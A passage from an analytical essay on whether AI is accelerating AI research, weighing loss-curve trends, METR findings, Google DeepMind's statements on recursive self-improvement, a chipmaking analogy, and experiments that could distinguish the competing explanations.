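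The acceleration in loss doesn't appear in two broad indexes of finished models' capabilities. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Kaplan also cautions that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) nevertheless reports that METR's own tests show rapid gains in skills needed for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

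Google DeepMind's statements seem to contradict each other. In October 2026 the company reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that its progress had not sped up significantly. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

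Both statements could be true. Chipmakers could not have kept to Moore's law without computers, but the pace did not increase, because each doubling was harder than the last. AI may likewise be doing a large and growing share of the work at Google while the work gets harder at about the same rate. An interview with a chief executive is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but the trend can't show how fast Google would have progressed without AI.

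### Observations that would favor each view

How long the acceleration lasts should help distinguish between the explanations. If OpenAI was applying a backlog of human research, its loss curve should flatten once the backlog and the spare computing power run out. If reasoning models explain Anthropic's gains, each laboratory's pace should roughly double once and then hold steady. A second acceleration at the same laboratory, without a matching increase in its computing power, would be hard to explain unless AI was doing more of the research.

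How laboratories divide their chips would also help show whether the elasticity is above or below 1. AI researchers and their experiments run on the same GPUs. If the elasticity is below 1, then as AI researchers become cheaper to run, a laboratory should give a growing share of its chips to experiments, because it is short of them. If the elasticity is above 1, it should give a growing share to the AI researchers. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits an elasticity below 1, but a laboratory could say the same if it were above 1.

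The comparison with chipmaking would be supported if methods that AI agents discover in small runs often fail in large ones. Large runs would then remain as necessary as test wafers, and the months they take would limit the pace of research. If the methods usually carry over, small runs can replace large ones in a way that process simulators never quite could replace test wafers. Epoch AI plans to repeat and expand its test. If a model then invents a method comparable to SDPO, and the method is honestly reported and still useful in a much larger model, that would remove one of the main pieces of evidence against automated research.

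AI laboratories could also carry out Yudkowsky's thought experiment. A company could restrict randomly chosen teams to year-old AI models for a few months, give every team the same computing for experiments, and have outsiders judge the results without knowing which team produced them. If the restricted teams fell far behind, that would show that AI was speeding up research, an effect chipmakers never measured for their own computers. If they fell only slightly behind, something else would be limiting progress, and giving some teams ten times the computing would show whether it was the capacity to run experiments.
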